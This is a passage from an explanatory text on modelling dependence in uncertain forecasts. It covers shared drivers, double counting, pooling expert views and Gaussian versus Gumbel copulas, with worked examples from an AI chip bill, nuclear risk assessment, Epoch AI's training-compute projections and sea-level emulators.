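Now suppose that the first panel forecasts the number of chips the developer will order, instead of its budget. The median is 3.33 million, with the same standard deviation of 0.8 and the same coefficient of 0.6. The forecaster wants to know the bill, which is orders multiplied by price. Adding the two equations gives

ln(bill) = ln($100 billion) + 0.9D + U + V

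The variance is 0.9² + 0.28 + 0.07 = 1.16, compared with 0.80 for independent draws. With independent draws, dividing and multiplying the median of $100 billion by 3.15 gives an 80% interval of $32–315 billion. With the shared driver, the factor is 3.98 and the interval widens to $25–398 billion. A developer that wanted a 90% chance of being able to pay would therefore have to set aside $83 billion more than under independence.

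For two quantities with driver coefficients a and b, the general formulas are:

variance of ln(x ÷ y) = σx² + σy² − 2ab

variance of ln(x × y) = σx² + σy² + 2ab

The sign of ab depends on whether the driver moves the two quantities in the same direction. Demand raises both orders and prices, so ab is positive. A rapid expansion of chip factories would lower prices and might lead developers to order more, which would make ab negative. If the coefficients were 0.6 for orders and −0.3 for price, cheap chips would partly offset large orders and the range for the bill would narrow. The table gives the number by which to divide and multiply the median in each case, keeping the example's figures:

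| Effect of the driver | Dividing one quantity by the other | Multiplying the quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Moves both in the same direction | 2.34 | 3.98 |
| None (independent draws) | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Moves them in opposite directions | 3.98 | 2.34 |

Forecasters therefore cannot tell whether independent sampling will make the simulated distribution too narrow or too wide until they have written down the formula and the direction of the driver's effect on each quantity.

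For a longer formula, the forecaster adds the coefficients of the quantities that the formula multiplies and subtracts those of the quantities it divides by. The square of this net coefficient is the driver's contribution to the variance in logs. With independent draws, the contribution is instead the sum of the squares of the individual coefficients. Suppose a boom also speeds up chip design, so that performance per chip has a coefficient of 0.2. The net coefficient for budget ÷ price × performance is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Its square is 0.25, compared with 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.49 for independent draws, so the shared driver still narrows the result.

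The net coefficient also shows how much a better forecast of demand would help. Demand accounts for about 20% of the variance in the number of chips (0.09 of 0.44) and 70% of the variance in the bill (0.81 of 1.16). Someone forecasting the bill should therefore spend much of their effort on demand, while someone forecasting the number of chips would learn more by studying the developer's own finances, which account for most of the variance in U.

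### Shared failure rates in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers dealt with an extreme form of this problem decades ago. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) to estimate how often combinations of failures could damage a reactor. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) draws on Apostolakis and Kaplan's *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), which describes what happens when a plant contains identical parts.

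Individual valves fail so rarely that engineers have too little data to estimate each one's reliability. Song and Kim (2023) explain in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* that engineers therefore combine the records of similar valves and assume that the valves all have the same failure probability, λ. The engineers do not know λ exactly, but the same value applies to every valve, so a simulation should draw λ once per run and use it for all of them.

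Suppose a system fails only if two such valves both fail, and λ is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The system's failure probability is 1 in 10,000 if λ is 1% and 9 in 10,000 if λ is 3%, so the average is 5 in 10,000. A simulation that draws λ separately for each valve gives an average of 2% × 2%, or 4 in 10,000. In half of its runs, it uses 1% for one valve and 3% for the other, although the valves are identical.

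If E stands for the mean over the engineers' uncertainty, the correct average is E[λ²] and the incorrect one is E[λ]². The definition of variance connects them:

E[λ²] = E[λ]² + variance of λ

The difference between E[λ²] and (E[λ])² is the variance of λ, so E[λ²] is larger unless the engineers know λ exactly. This holds even if the valves fail independently once λ is known, because the dependence comes entirely from the engineers' uncertainty about λ, which affects both valves.

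Separate draws can cause large errors. Using data from Apostolakis and Kaplan, the NRC considers two valves that each have a mean failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000. The correct mean for the system is 6.0 failures per million attempts, but separate draws give about 2.3. They understate the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of about 50.

For a lognormal λ and n identical parts that must all fail, Song and Kim give the ratio of the correct mean to the incorrect one as

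E[λⁿ] ÷ E[λ]ⁿ = e^(n(n − 1)σ² ÷ 2)

If the 95th percentile of λ is five times the median, σ is about 0.98, and the ratio is 2.6 for two parts and almost 18 for three. The shape of the distribution matters more as the number of parts grows. A gamma distribution, another common choice for failure rates, gives the same ratio for two parts if it has the same mean and variance, but only about 11 for three. Song and Kim prove that the lognormal ratio is always at least as large as the gamma ratio. The estimated risk for highly redundant systems therefore depends partly on a tail about which the engineers have little data.

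The same mathematics applies to the chip bill. If two lognormal quantities share a driver, with coefficients a and b, the correct mean of their product is e^(ab) times the mean from independent draws. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.3, the factor is 1.20, and the mean bill rises from $149 billion to $179 billion. Two identical valves are the limiting case in which the driver is λ itself, so a and b both equal σ and nothing else varies.

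Understating the mean matters for nuclear safety because most of the NRC's risk limits apply to the mean. A large risk assessment also contains so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard those with frequencies below a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. If they calculate the frequencies with separate draws, they may discard combinations that belong above the cutoff, which lowers the estimated total risk further. The American standard discussed in the NRC guidance requires analysts to account for the shared parameter at its highest grade. At the middle grade, they may leave it out if they show that it makes no significant difference.

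### A shared growth rate in a model of AI progress

A recent model of AI research has a shared input of the same kind. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether improvements in AI software could speed up AI research enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, even with a fixed amount of computing hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, this requires two ratios to exceed one:

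efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research labour

capability returns = growth in capability ÷ growth in research labour

Efficiency is the amount of AI research that a unit of computing can produce on tasks that AI already performs. Capability growth measures how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, adjusted for how easily one kind of research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli estimates capability growth from four inputs, including growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Those four, plus efficiency growth and research labour growth, are the model's six uncertain inputs.

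The simulation draws the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The two ratios are still dependent because each run uses the same value for growth in research labour in both denominators, so a low value raises both ratios. Efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of the draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the input ranges are meant only to cover the published evidence.

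The shared denominator has little effect on that figure. If the two ratios were independent, both would exceed one in 48% of draws (0.56 × 0.85). In the simulation, growth in research labour varies only from about 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and the other inputs contribute much more to the spread of each ratio. Published estimates of efficiency growth, for example, differ by an order of magnitude.

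The shared input cancels out in another of the paper's results. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws, so Tadepalli identifies efficiency as the likely bottleneck. Both returns are ratios with growth in research labour as the denominator, so that growth cannot affect which is lower. Drawing a separate growth value for each ratio would have added irrelevant noise to the comparison.

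Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. This is a good reason to expect unrelated measurement errors, but the quantities themselves could still have a common cause. In the model, efficiency and capability both improve as a single underlying level of AI technology rises, so unusually fast technical progress would raise both numerators. Allowing for this would probably increase the share of draws in which both ratios exceed one. If each ratio kept its current distribution, the increase could not be very large, because efficiency returns exceed one in only 56% of draws. If the ratios instead tended to move in opposite directions, the share could fall as low as 41%.

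## When the driver itself is uncertain

The simulation of the chip bill drew demand from a standard normal distribution, as if the forecaster already knew how likely each level of demand was. The choice of distribution matters because demand accounts for 70% of the variance in the log of the bill. A forecaster can fix demand at one level in each scenario, give it a single distribution, pool several experts' distributions for it, or keep those distributions separate in a two-level simulation.

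The formula for the bill is still

ln(bill) = ln($100 billion) + 0.9D + U + V

D is demand, and U and V, which have a combined variance of 0.35, represent everything else. Suppose two specialists in AI demand disagree about D. The cautious one gives it a normal distribution centred on −0.8 and the optimistic one gives it a normal distribution centred on +0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.6.

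| Treatment of demand | Median bill | 80% interval | Chance of a bill above $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at its median | $100 billion | $47–213 billion | 12% |
| One standard normal distribution | $100 billion | $25–398 billion | 26% |
| Linear pool of the two experts | $100 billion | $25–408 billion | 28% |
| Average of the two experts' quantiles | $100 billion | $36–279 billion | 19% |
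| Two-level: cautious expert | $49 billion | $17–136 billion | 4% |
| Two-level: optimistic expert | $205 billion | $74–573 billion | 51% |

### Fixing the driver in scenarios

With demand fixed at its median, only U and V vary, and the 80% interval runs from the median divided by 2.13 to the median multiplied by 2.13. Repeating the calculation gives $15–67 billion with demand at its 10th percentile and $148–676 billion with demand at its 90th. If demand reaches a given level, the bill has an 80% chance of falling in the matching range. The scenarios do not account for how likely each level of demand is, so they give no overall probability for any bill.

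Readers can easily forget that each scenario's range assumes a particular level of demand. A developer that set aside $213 billion, the top of the median scenario's range, might expect a 10% chance of falling short. If demand has a standard normal distribution, the chance is 24%. Setting aside $676 billion, the top of the high-demand range, errs toward caution, because the bill exceeds that amount only about 4% of the time.

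Scenarios are standard in climate science. Kopp and colleagues explain, in an article on communicating uncertainty about sea level, that projections of sea-level rise typically depend on an assumed path for greenhouse gas emissions. This suits a government choosing an emissions policy, because it wants to compare the results of its options and has little use for the probability that it will choose each one. A chip buyer does not choose worldwide demand, so it also needs a probability for each demand scenario. Scenarios without probabilities still help a buyer who knows more about demand than the forecaster does. Scenarios are also common in AI forecasting. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, included "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios alongside its median projection of the number of large models.

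### One distribution or a pool

Giving demand a single distribution turns the conditional ranges into one overall range. If that distribution is right, the bill has a 10% chance of exceeding $398 billion. The result is sensitive to the distribution's width. If demand had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the factor on either side of the median would rise from 3.98 to 6.6.

When experts disagree about the driver, the choice of pooling rule matters as much as it did for chip prices. The linear pool of the two experts has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, 64% of it from their disagreement, while averaging their quantiles gives a variance of 0.36. The factor for the bill is about 4.1 with the linear pool and 2.8 with averaged quantiles, and the bill's 90th percentile differs between the two by almost $130 billion.

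The pool gives nearly the same interval for the bill as the standard normal distribution because the two have the same mean and variance. The pool for demand has a different shape, with two humps and a dip at the middle value, which both experts consider fairly unlikely. U and V blur the two humps into one in the simulated distribution for the bill, so a reader who saw only that curve could not tell that it came from two people with opposing views.

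The curve also doesn't show what might reduce the uncertainty. Of the bill's total variance of 1.16, 45% comes from disagreement about demand, 25% from the uncertainty each expert admits, and 30% from U and V. The forecaster might reduce the 45% with fairly little effort by asking the two experts why they disagree. Reducing the rest requires new information about demand, the developer or the chip market.

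### Keeping the views apart

In a two-level simulation, an outer loop picks a view and an inner loop runs the whole simulation under that view. The forecaster then reports a separate distribution for each view. The cautious expert's view implies a 4% chance of a bill above $200 billion, and the optimistic expert's implies 51%. The pool averages these to 28%, a figure neither expert would accept.

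A reader of the two-level results can apply other weights without rerunning the simulation. If new sales data made the optimistic expert three times as credible as the cautious one, the probability would rise to 0.75 × 51% + 0.25 × 4%, or 39%. Equal weights reproduce the linear pool exactly, because pooling the experts' demand distributions before the simulation gives the same answer as pooling the simulated bills afterwards.

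Risk analysts more often use the two levels to separate variability from uncertainty. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) cites assessments of *E. coli* in milk pasteurised on farms, where faecal contamination of the tank varies between milkings and the assessors had only expert judgement about it. In this kind of analysis, the outer loop draws a mean and a variance from the experts' distributions, and the inner loop draws individual values with that mean and variance. If the results change greatly between outer draws, better data on the mean and variance would be worth collecting. The method can put an uncertainty range around any feature of the variation, such as a percentile, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018).

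The chip bill for 2030 has no equivalent of repeated milkings, because 2030 will happen only once. The forecaster therefore has to judge what belongs in the outer loop. If demand goes there, the output is a set of scenarios with probabilities. Putting the experts there is more useful to readers who want to decide whom to believe.

Running a complete simulation for every view is quick in a spreadsheet but slow if each run takes hours. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022), which studies a severe accident in a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor, uses a single loop instead. In one of its test cases, three experts agree on an input's range but not on the shape of its distribution. One claims to know only the range, for example, and another adds that the most likely value is 0.4.

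The analyst can use a single loop for every expert by reweighting the same runs. For each expert, a run's weight is the expert's density at the value drawn, divided by the density that the computer drew from. Suppose the computer draws demand from a standard normal distribution and gets D = 1. That run has a weight of 2.6 in the optimistic expert's results and 0.03 in the cautious expert's. The method becomes unreliable if an expert favours values that the computer seldom draws, because a few heavily weighted runs then determine the answer.

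The main drawback of keeping views separate is the number of results readers must interpret. Two views produce two curves, but three views on each of four inputs produce 81. Kopp and colleagues observe that a complete account of uncertainty is too complicated for many uses, and that coastal policies often rely on a small set of scenarios instead. A reasonable compromise is to report the pooled distribution along with the results under each view of the most important driver.

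### Counting the driver twice

All of these treatments assume that U and V exclude uncertainty about demand. As with the number of chips, adding demand to the panels' original intervals counts that uncertainty twice. The variance of the bill becomes 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.61 instead of 1.16, the factor grows from 3.98 to about 5.1, and the 80% interval widens from $25–398 billion to $20–508 billion. Most of the increase comes from the orders panel. The factor is 4.9 if only that panel makes the mistake and 4.2 if only the price panel does.

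A related error occurs when software treats each appearance of a variable as a separate uncertain number. The expressions a(b + c) and ab + ac are equal, but *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) points out that the second can then give a wider range. If a lies between 1 and 2, b is 3 and c is −2, then a(b + c) lies between 1 and 2. Calculating ab and ac separately and adding their ranges gives −1 to 4. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this error by using one value of a throughout each run. It cannot avoid double counting in the chip example, because the program cannot detect the second copy of demand inside the panels' intervals.

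The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, describes how the hidden copy arises. In its *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, a programme manager gives $22 million as the worst-case cost of an airframe. The manager may be thinking of a shortage of materials, poor labour productivity or both, and may also have raised the figure to allow for general uncertainty. An analyst who then adds a separate risk of material shortages could be counting the same shortage twice.

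GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* suggests keeping both kinds of estimate, using ranges for bias and general uncertainty and drivers for identifiable events that managers may be able to prevent or reduce. The analyst has to tell interviewees which events the drivers will cover, so that they leave those events out of their ranges.

In the chip example, asking "How many chips will the developer order in 2030?" invites the panel to include every source of uncertainty. A safer question would be: "Suppose you know that worldwide revenue from AI products in 2030 will be $1 trillion. How many chips will the developer order, and what are your 10th and 90th percentiles?" It is about something observable, in line with *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which warns against asking experts for variances and other complex quantities. Few semiconductor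 or finance specialists could say what proportion of their variance comes from demand.

EFSA isolated sources of uncertainty in a similar way in *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*. The assessors asked by what factor the median estimate of the safety margin would change if perfect information resolved all the uncertainties about exposure, then asked the same about toxicology. Before anyone answered, the group agreed on what perfect information would include, such as actual food consumption and results from a perfect set of toxicity studies. Without that agreement, two experts might have assigned the same gap in knowledge to different categories, or to both.

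A forecaster can test whether a panel has understood the supposition by asking for both kinds of interval. In logs, the variances should satisfy

overall variance = average variance at a known level of demand + variance of the medians as demand changes

On the log scale, the variance of orders is 0.64, of which 0.28 would remain if demand were known and 0.36 comes from uncertainty about demand. The panel's overall 80% interval is 1.2–9.3 million chips, but if demand were known to be at its median, the interval should narrow to 1.7–6.6 million. If the panel gives equally wide intervals whether or not demand is known, while its medians rise with demand, its answers are inconsistent.

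A mismatch can arise even when the forecaster has counted nothing twice. Suppose demand specialists give the driver a standard deviation of 1.5. The simulated variance for orders is then 0.36 × 1.5² + 0.28 = 1.09, well above the orders panel's 0.64, because the simulation has replaced the panel's view of demand with the specialists' wider one. Forecasters usually consult specialists to make this replacement, but they should tell the orders panel about the difference in case the panel knows something the specialists do not.

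### Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute

In 2022, Epoch AI projected how much compute developers would use to train the largest AI models in each decade up to 2080. Since about 2010, training compute had doubled roughly every six months, compared with about every 20 months in earlier decades. The faster pace required spending to grow much faster than the economy, which could not continue indefinitely. The projection's main driver was therefore the "reversion date", when growth would return to the slower trend.

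Epoch AI considered three views of that date, which differed in how quickly computing would become cheaper:

| View | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Extra time from specialised hardware | Fast growth continues for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Very little | About 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 years | About 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | About 18 years | 0.05 |

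Cheaper computing extends the fast trend because developers can scale up for longer before the cost becomes prohibitive. Epoch AI turned each view into a distribution of dates and combined the three in a linear pool, with weights based on its best guesses. For each of 10,000 paths, the simulation drew one reversion date and estimated the fast and slow growth rates from random resamples of the historical data. The date applied to the whole path, so an early reversion lowered compute in 2040, 2050 and all later years together.

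These are the results, in FLOP for the largest training run:

| Year | Low end of range | Median | High end of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.33 | 10^25.90 | 10^26.14 |
| 2030 | 10^26.71 | 10^28.67 | 10^29.47 |
| 2040 | 10^29.27 | 10^32.42 | 10^34.71 |
| 2050 | 10^31.78 | 10^35.26 | 10^38.86 |

The top of the range is about 6 times the bottom in 2025 and about 275,000 times in 2040. Epoch AI compared the paths with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute a transformative AI model might need. The projection passes the median of Cotra's estimates in August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060.

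Pooling the three views hid how much the result depended on them. If growth switched abruptly from a 6-month to a 20-month doubling time, each year the switch was delayed would multiply all later compute by about 2.6. By 2040, the middle view would give 49 times as much compute as the bearish view, and the bullish view about 16,000 times as much. The bullish view received only 5% of the weight but accounts for 58% of the variance between the three central dates, because its date is so far from the other two. Epoch AI partly addressed this by publishing a notebook in which readers could set their own weights.

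The published formula also differs slightly from the text. Growth in each path was a blend of the fast and slow rates, and according to the text, the weight on the fast rate falls to one half at the reversion date. Under the formula, the weight is 0.61 at that date and reaches one half about 18% later, so a path with a nominal reversion in 2030 doesn't reach one half until mid-2031.

Epoch AI described the results as projections rather than predictions because they extended past trends without considering everything that might change those trends. Comparing them with what happened still shows which uncertainties the simulation left out. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Later that year, Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. That is more than six times the projection's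 median for 2025, 3.6 times the top of its 2025 range, and close to the bottom of its 2030 range.

A wrong reversion date cannot explain much of this miss, since even the bearish view put the date around 2030. Faster growth explains some of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The projection's six-month doubling time means 4-fold growth a year. Over three years, the faster rate gives a result roughly twice as large.

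Much of the remaining gap probably comes from variation that the simulation left out. Its paths differed in their growth rates and reversion dates, which correspond to D in the chip example, but the formula had no equivalent of U to let an individual model lie above or below the trend. Companies train record-breaking models at irregular intervals, and a single developer that spends unusually heavily can exceed the trend by a wide margin.

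Resampling the historical data also understated uncertainty about the growth rate. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI estimated from data before June 2020 that notable models as a group had grown 3.2-fold a year, while models among the ten largest at their release had grown 6.9-fold. Over three years, that difference compounds to a factor of ten, which is more than the projection's entire range for 2025. Resampling captures the noise within one set of models but not the uncertainty about which models to include.

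The same update found that growth since early 2022 had been about 4.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 11.8). The fast trend has therefore lasted through the first four years of the projection. That rules out a very early reversion but is weak evidence on whether the bearish, middle or bullish view is right. Growth from Grok 4's level would have to slow to about 2.5-fold a year for the largest run in 2030 to match the projection's median of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

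Forecasters have since identified causes of a slowdown that the three views did not separate. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth was likely to slow soon because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before committing more. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips to compensate. A third cause is the world's supply of chips, because a developer's compute can grow faster than the total supply only while its share is rising. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

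These causes could take effect at different times and reduce growth by different amounts. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*. If that growth continued after the leading developers' share stopped rising, training compute might grow about 2.5-fold a year for a while, well above the 1.5-fold rate to which the 2022 paths reverted. A single reversion date cannot represent this intermediate stage. A forecaster repeating the exercise could ask experts about each cause separately, and what growth rate they would expect after it took effect.

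### Separating the driver from the response in sea-level models

Forecasters who agree on the driver can still disagree about its effects. *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (Nauels, Möller and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) measured this kind of disagreement separately from disagreement about the driver. It compared seven emulators, which are simplified sea-level models that run quickly enough for large simulations. One of them can combine its components in seven ways, so the comparison covered 13 sets of projections.

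Most emulators include a climate model that converts emissions into air temperature and ocean heat, which then drive the sea-level calculations. Two emulators' results could therefore differ because of their projected warming or because of how they translate warming into sea-level rise. To separate these causes, Nauels and colleagues ran the emulators in two ways. In the native runs, each emulator that had its own climate model used it. In the other runs, every emulator received the same 600 simulated paths of temperature and ocean heat from the climate model MAGICC, so any differences between emulators had to come from the sea-level models.

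Giving the emulators a common climate changed the results very little. Under the highest emissions scenario, their median projections for 2300 still ranged from around 2 to around 10 metres. Most of the disagreement concerned the Antarctic ice sheet, whose contribution ranged from less than 0.5 metres to more than 8. The emulators differ especially in whether and how they represent unstable retreat of ice that rests on the sea floor. One configuration takes its ice-sheet contributions from structured expert judgement.

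The finding that sea-level models matter more than climate models means only that replacing one climate model with another made little difference, partly because the climate models gave similar results to begin with. It does not mean that uncertainty about warming is unimportant within each emulator, since the 600 common paths differ from one another. The comparison also did not test how much emissions matter, because both sets of runs fixed emissions in scenarios. Emissions have a large effect, with the central projection for 2300 rising from 0.93 metres in the scenario with the lowest emissions to 5.59 metres in the one with the highest.

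Changing the driver can also bias the projections of a model calibrated with a different driver. Suppose an emulator's own climate model warms slowly. To match past sea-level rise, its ice and oceans must be calibrated to respond strongly to each degree of warming. Combining that strong response with a faster-warming climate model would exaggerate future sea-level rise, and the opposite pairing would understate it. Nauels and colleagues warn that switching to MAGICC can create biases of this kind. The BRICK emulator's Antarctic projections differed markedly between the two sets of runs, but the two versions of BRICK had been calibrated with different climate models.

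The chip forecaster faces the same risk when combining a panel's conditional answers with someone else's distribution for demand. If the orders panel expects a weak market, it may have interpreted "$1 trillion in AI revenue" as an extraordinary boom and answered accordingly. If a demand specialist considers that figure ordinary, the simulation would often use answers that the panel meant for an exceptional case. Defining the driver precisely helps, but the forecaster should also ask what else each panel assumed about a world with that level of demand.

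Nauels and colleagues summarised the 13 sets of projections with a probability box, which shows the models' disagreement without weighting them. The box runs from the lowest 17th percentile of any model to the highest 83rd percentile. For 2300, under a scenario often used to represent current policies, that is 0.97 to 11.00 metres of sea-level rise. Under every model, the chance of a rise within that range is at least 66%, but the box does not show how likely a rise of more than, say, 5 metres is. A similar box for the chip bill would run from the cautious expert's 10th percentile to the optimistic expert's 90th, or $17–573 billion. Each expert gives that range about a 90% chance.

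Agreement among the emulators was weaker evidence than it appeared. Their projections for glaciers and for the expansion of warming seawater were close largely because many of them used similar equations and the same calibration data. Most also used the same dataset for changes in water stored on land. An error in shared data would affect every emulator that used it, just as an error in a report would affect every expert who relied on it.

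## Dependence that the driver does not explain

The chip simulation draws U and V separately, so it leaves out any link between budget and price other than demand. If such a link exists, the forecaster has to account for the remaining dependence.

The simplest explanation is a second shared cause. At any given level of demand, cheap credit would let the developer spend more and let its rivals bid up the price of chips. Uncertainty about a shared mechanism also creates dependence. Glaciologists are unsure how fast ice that rests on the sea floor can retreat. Evidence of rapid retreat in West Antarctica would lead many of them to raise their forecasts for East Antarctica too, even with no change in expected warming. Grandey (2024), in *Modelling dependence between the ice-sheet components of sea-level rise*, attributes the dependence between ice sheets to uncertainty about both the climate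 and ice-sheet processes.

The remaining dependence can be negative. *Correlations Between Sea-Level Components Are Driven by Regional Climate Change* uses projections from 14 Earth system models. In these projections, a large loss of Antarctic ice tends to accompany a smaller sea-level rise in the North Atlantic from changes in seawater density and currents.

If c is the correlation between U and V, the variances in the running example become:

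variance of ln(chips) = 0.44 − 0.28c

variance of ln(bill) = 1.16 + 0.28c

When c is 0.5, the 80% interval for the number of chips narrows from 1.4–7.8 million to 1.7–6.7 million, and the interval for the bill widens from $25–398 billion to $23–431 billion. The changes are modest because demand accounts for more than half of the variance of each quantity's logarithm. If the driver explained less of that variance, the remaining dependence could matter more than the driver.

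### A second driver or an elicited correlation

A forecaster who can name the second cause can add it to the simulation as another driver. Suppose an index of credit conditions is standard normal and has coefficients of 0.35 for the budget and 0.2 for the price. It creates a covariance of 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. Dividing this by 0.14, the product of the standard deviations of U and V, gives a correlation of 0.5. As with demand, the forecaster must subtract the variance due to credit from U and V to avoid counting it twice.

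Often nobody can name the cause, or there are many small ones. The forecaster can then ask experts how closely the quantities move together. A workable question is: "Suppose demand is at its median, and the developer's budget turns out to be above the median you would expect at that level of demand. What is the probability that the price of a chip is also above its median?" Independence implies an answer of 50%. If budget and price are jointly normal in logs at that level of demand, an answer of p implies a correlation of

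c = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

so an answer of two in three gives 0.5.

Experts answering this question may show illusory correlation, which Werner and colleagues describe as seeing a link that does not exist because examples of the two things occurring together come easily to mind. A semiconductor analyst who remembers one big boom may overestimate how often budgets and prices rise together. The usual advice against asking experts for quantities they cannot observe is weaker here, because Werner and colleagues find that such questions about dependence perform well in accuracy and consistency. A more practical difficulty in the chip example is finding someone who knows enough about both subjects to answer, since the finance panel knows about budgets and the semiconductor panel knows about prices.

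### Drawing correlated samples

Once the forecaster has a correlation, the simulation needs a way to impose it without changing the distributions that the panels gave. A copula does this. It is a function C that turns the two separate cumulative probabilities into a joint one:

probability that budget ≤ x and price ≤ y = C(F(x), G(y))

F(x) is the probability that the budget is at most x, and G(y) is the probability that the price is at most y. The Gaussian copula, which borrows its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution, is the easiest to simulate:

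1. Draw two independent values, Z₁ and Z₂, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Calculate W = cZ₁ + √(1 − c²) × Z₂. W also has a standard normal distribution, and its correlation with Z₁ is c.
3. Convert Z₁ and W to percentiles of the standard normal distribution.
4. Take the budget at the first percentile of its own distribution and the price at the second percentile of its own.
5. Put the budget and the price through the formula and record the result.

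Suppose a run has median demand and draws Z₁ = 1.2 and Z₂ = 0.4. With a c of 0.5, W is 0.6 + 0.866 × 0.4 = 0.95. Z₁ is then at the 88th percentile and W at the 83rd. At median demand, the 88th percentile of the budget is about $189 billion and the 83rd percentile of the price is about $38,500, so the developer can buy 4.9 million chips.

Steps 3 and 4 work for distributions of any shape, including those an expert has drawn by hand. For more than two quantities, the computer draws from a multivariate normal distribution with a table of correlations, one for every pair. Experts who judge the pairs one at a time can produce correlations that cannot all hold at once. For example, if the correlation is 0.9 between A and B and also between B and C, it must be at least 0.62 between A and C.

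### Why a Gaussian copula can miss joint extremes

Two copulas can agree about ordinary outcomes and differ greatly about extreme ones. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, compare copulas by the probability that one quantity exceeds a given percentile when the other has exceeded the same percentile:

(1 − 2p + C(p, p)) ÷ (1 − p)

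Here p is the percentile as a fraction, such as 0.95. The table applies the formula to a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.6 and to a Gumbel copula, which ties high values together more tightly:

| Copula | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.6 | 70% | 31% | 19% |
| Gumbel, parameter 1.65 | 70% | 50% | 48% |

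An expert asked only about medians would give the same answer, 70%, whether the Gaussian or the Gumbel copula was right. At more extreme percentiles, the probability keeps falling towards zero under the Gaussian copula, unless the quantities are perfectly correlated, but levels off at about 48% under the Gumbel copula. Statisticians call the second pattern tail dependence.

Tail dependence can have real causes. A developer's orders and the price of chips might vary for unrelated reasons in normal times, but a panic about shortages could push both to record levels. Orders and price would both exceed their 95th percentiles in 1.6% of runs under the table's Gaussian copula and 2.5% under its Gumbel copula. This difference matters for the bill, which is orders times price.

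To choose a copula, a forecaster therefore needs at least one answer about extremes as well as one about medians. But an expert's answers may not fit together. Kurowicka and colleagues matched experts' pairs of answers to five families of copula and found some combinations that none of the five could reproduce. One expert gave a 70% chance that runoff from Greenland would exceed its 95th percentile if the flow of Greenland's ice into the sea exceeded its own 95th percentile. Given that expert's other answers, the closest model gave only 47%.

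### What glaciologists judged

Those answers come from *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), the most thorough attempt to elicit remaining dependence. Thirteen experts met in Washington and nine near London in early 2018. They considered the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets under two paths for global temperature, one levelling off at 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and the other at 5 °C.

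For each ice sheet, the experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for three processes: discharge of ice into the sea, runoff of meltwater, and accumulation of snow. The contribution to sea level is discharge plus runoff minus accumulation. The experts also answered 16 calibration questions for the Classical Model. The analysts left out two experts who had misread the definitions or baseline, and gave weight to the eight whose accuracy scores were above 0.01. Two of those eight received 58% of the weight.

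Fixing the temperature separated the experts' views about ice from their views about how strongly emissions warm the climate. It also meant that global temperature could not explain any dependence they described.

Nine processes form 36 pairs, too many to ask about. Bamber and colleagues cut the list to ten pairs and added three links between ice sheets, all concerning discharge, as they explain in the supplement. For each pair, experts judged how likely one quantity was to exceed its median if the other did, then did the same for the 95th percentile. They could reply with a number or in words. The analysts combined each expert's answers in a vine copula, which builds a joint distribution for many quantities out of copulas for two at a time. They rejected the Gaussian copula, which common spreadsheet add-ons imposed, because a pilot study had suggested that tail dependence could be significant.

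The ice sheets' combined contribution to sea level by 2100 was:

| Warming | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Including dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%. In the supplement's comparison for 2300 with 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile of the total is 823 cm if the ice sheets are independent and 966 cm with the dependence the experts judged. It would be 1,208 cm if the three ice sheets always reached the same percentile together, because their 95th percentiles would then add up. The 966 cm figure is therefore a little over a third of the way from independence to perfect dependence.

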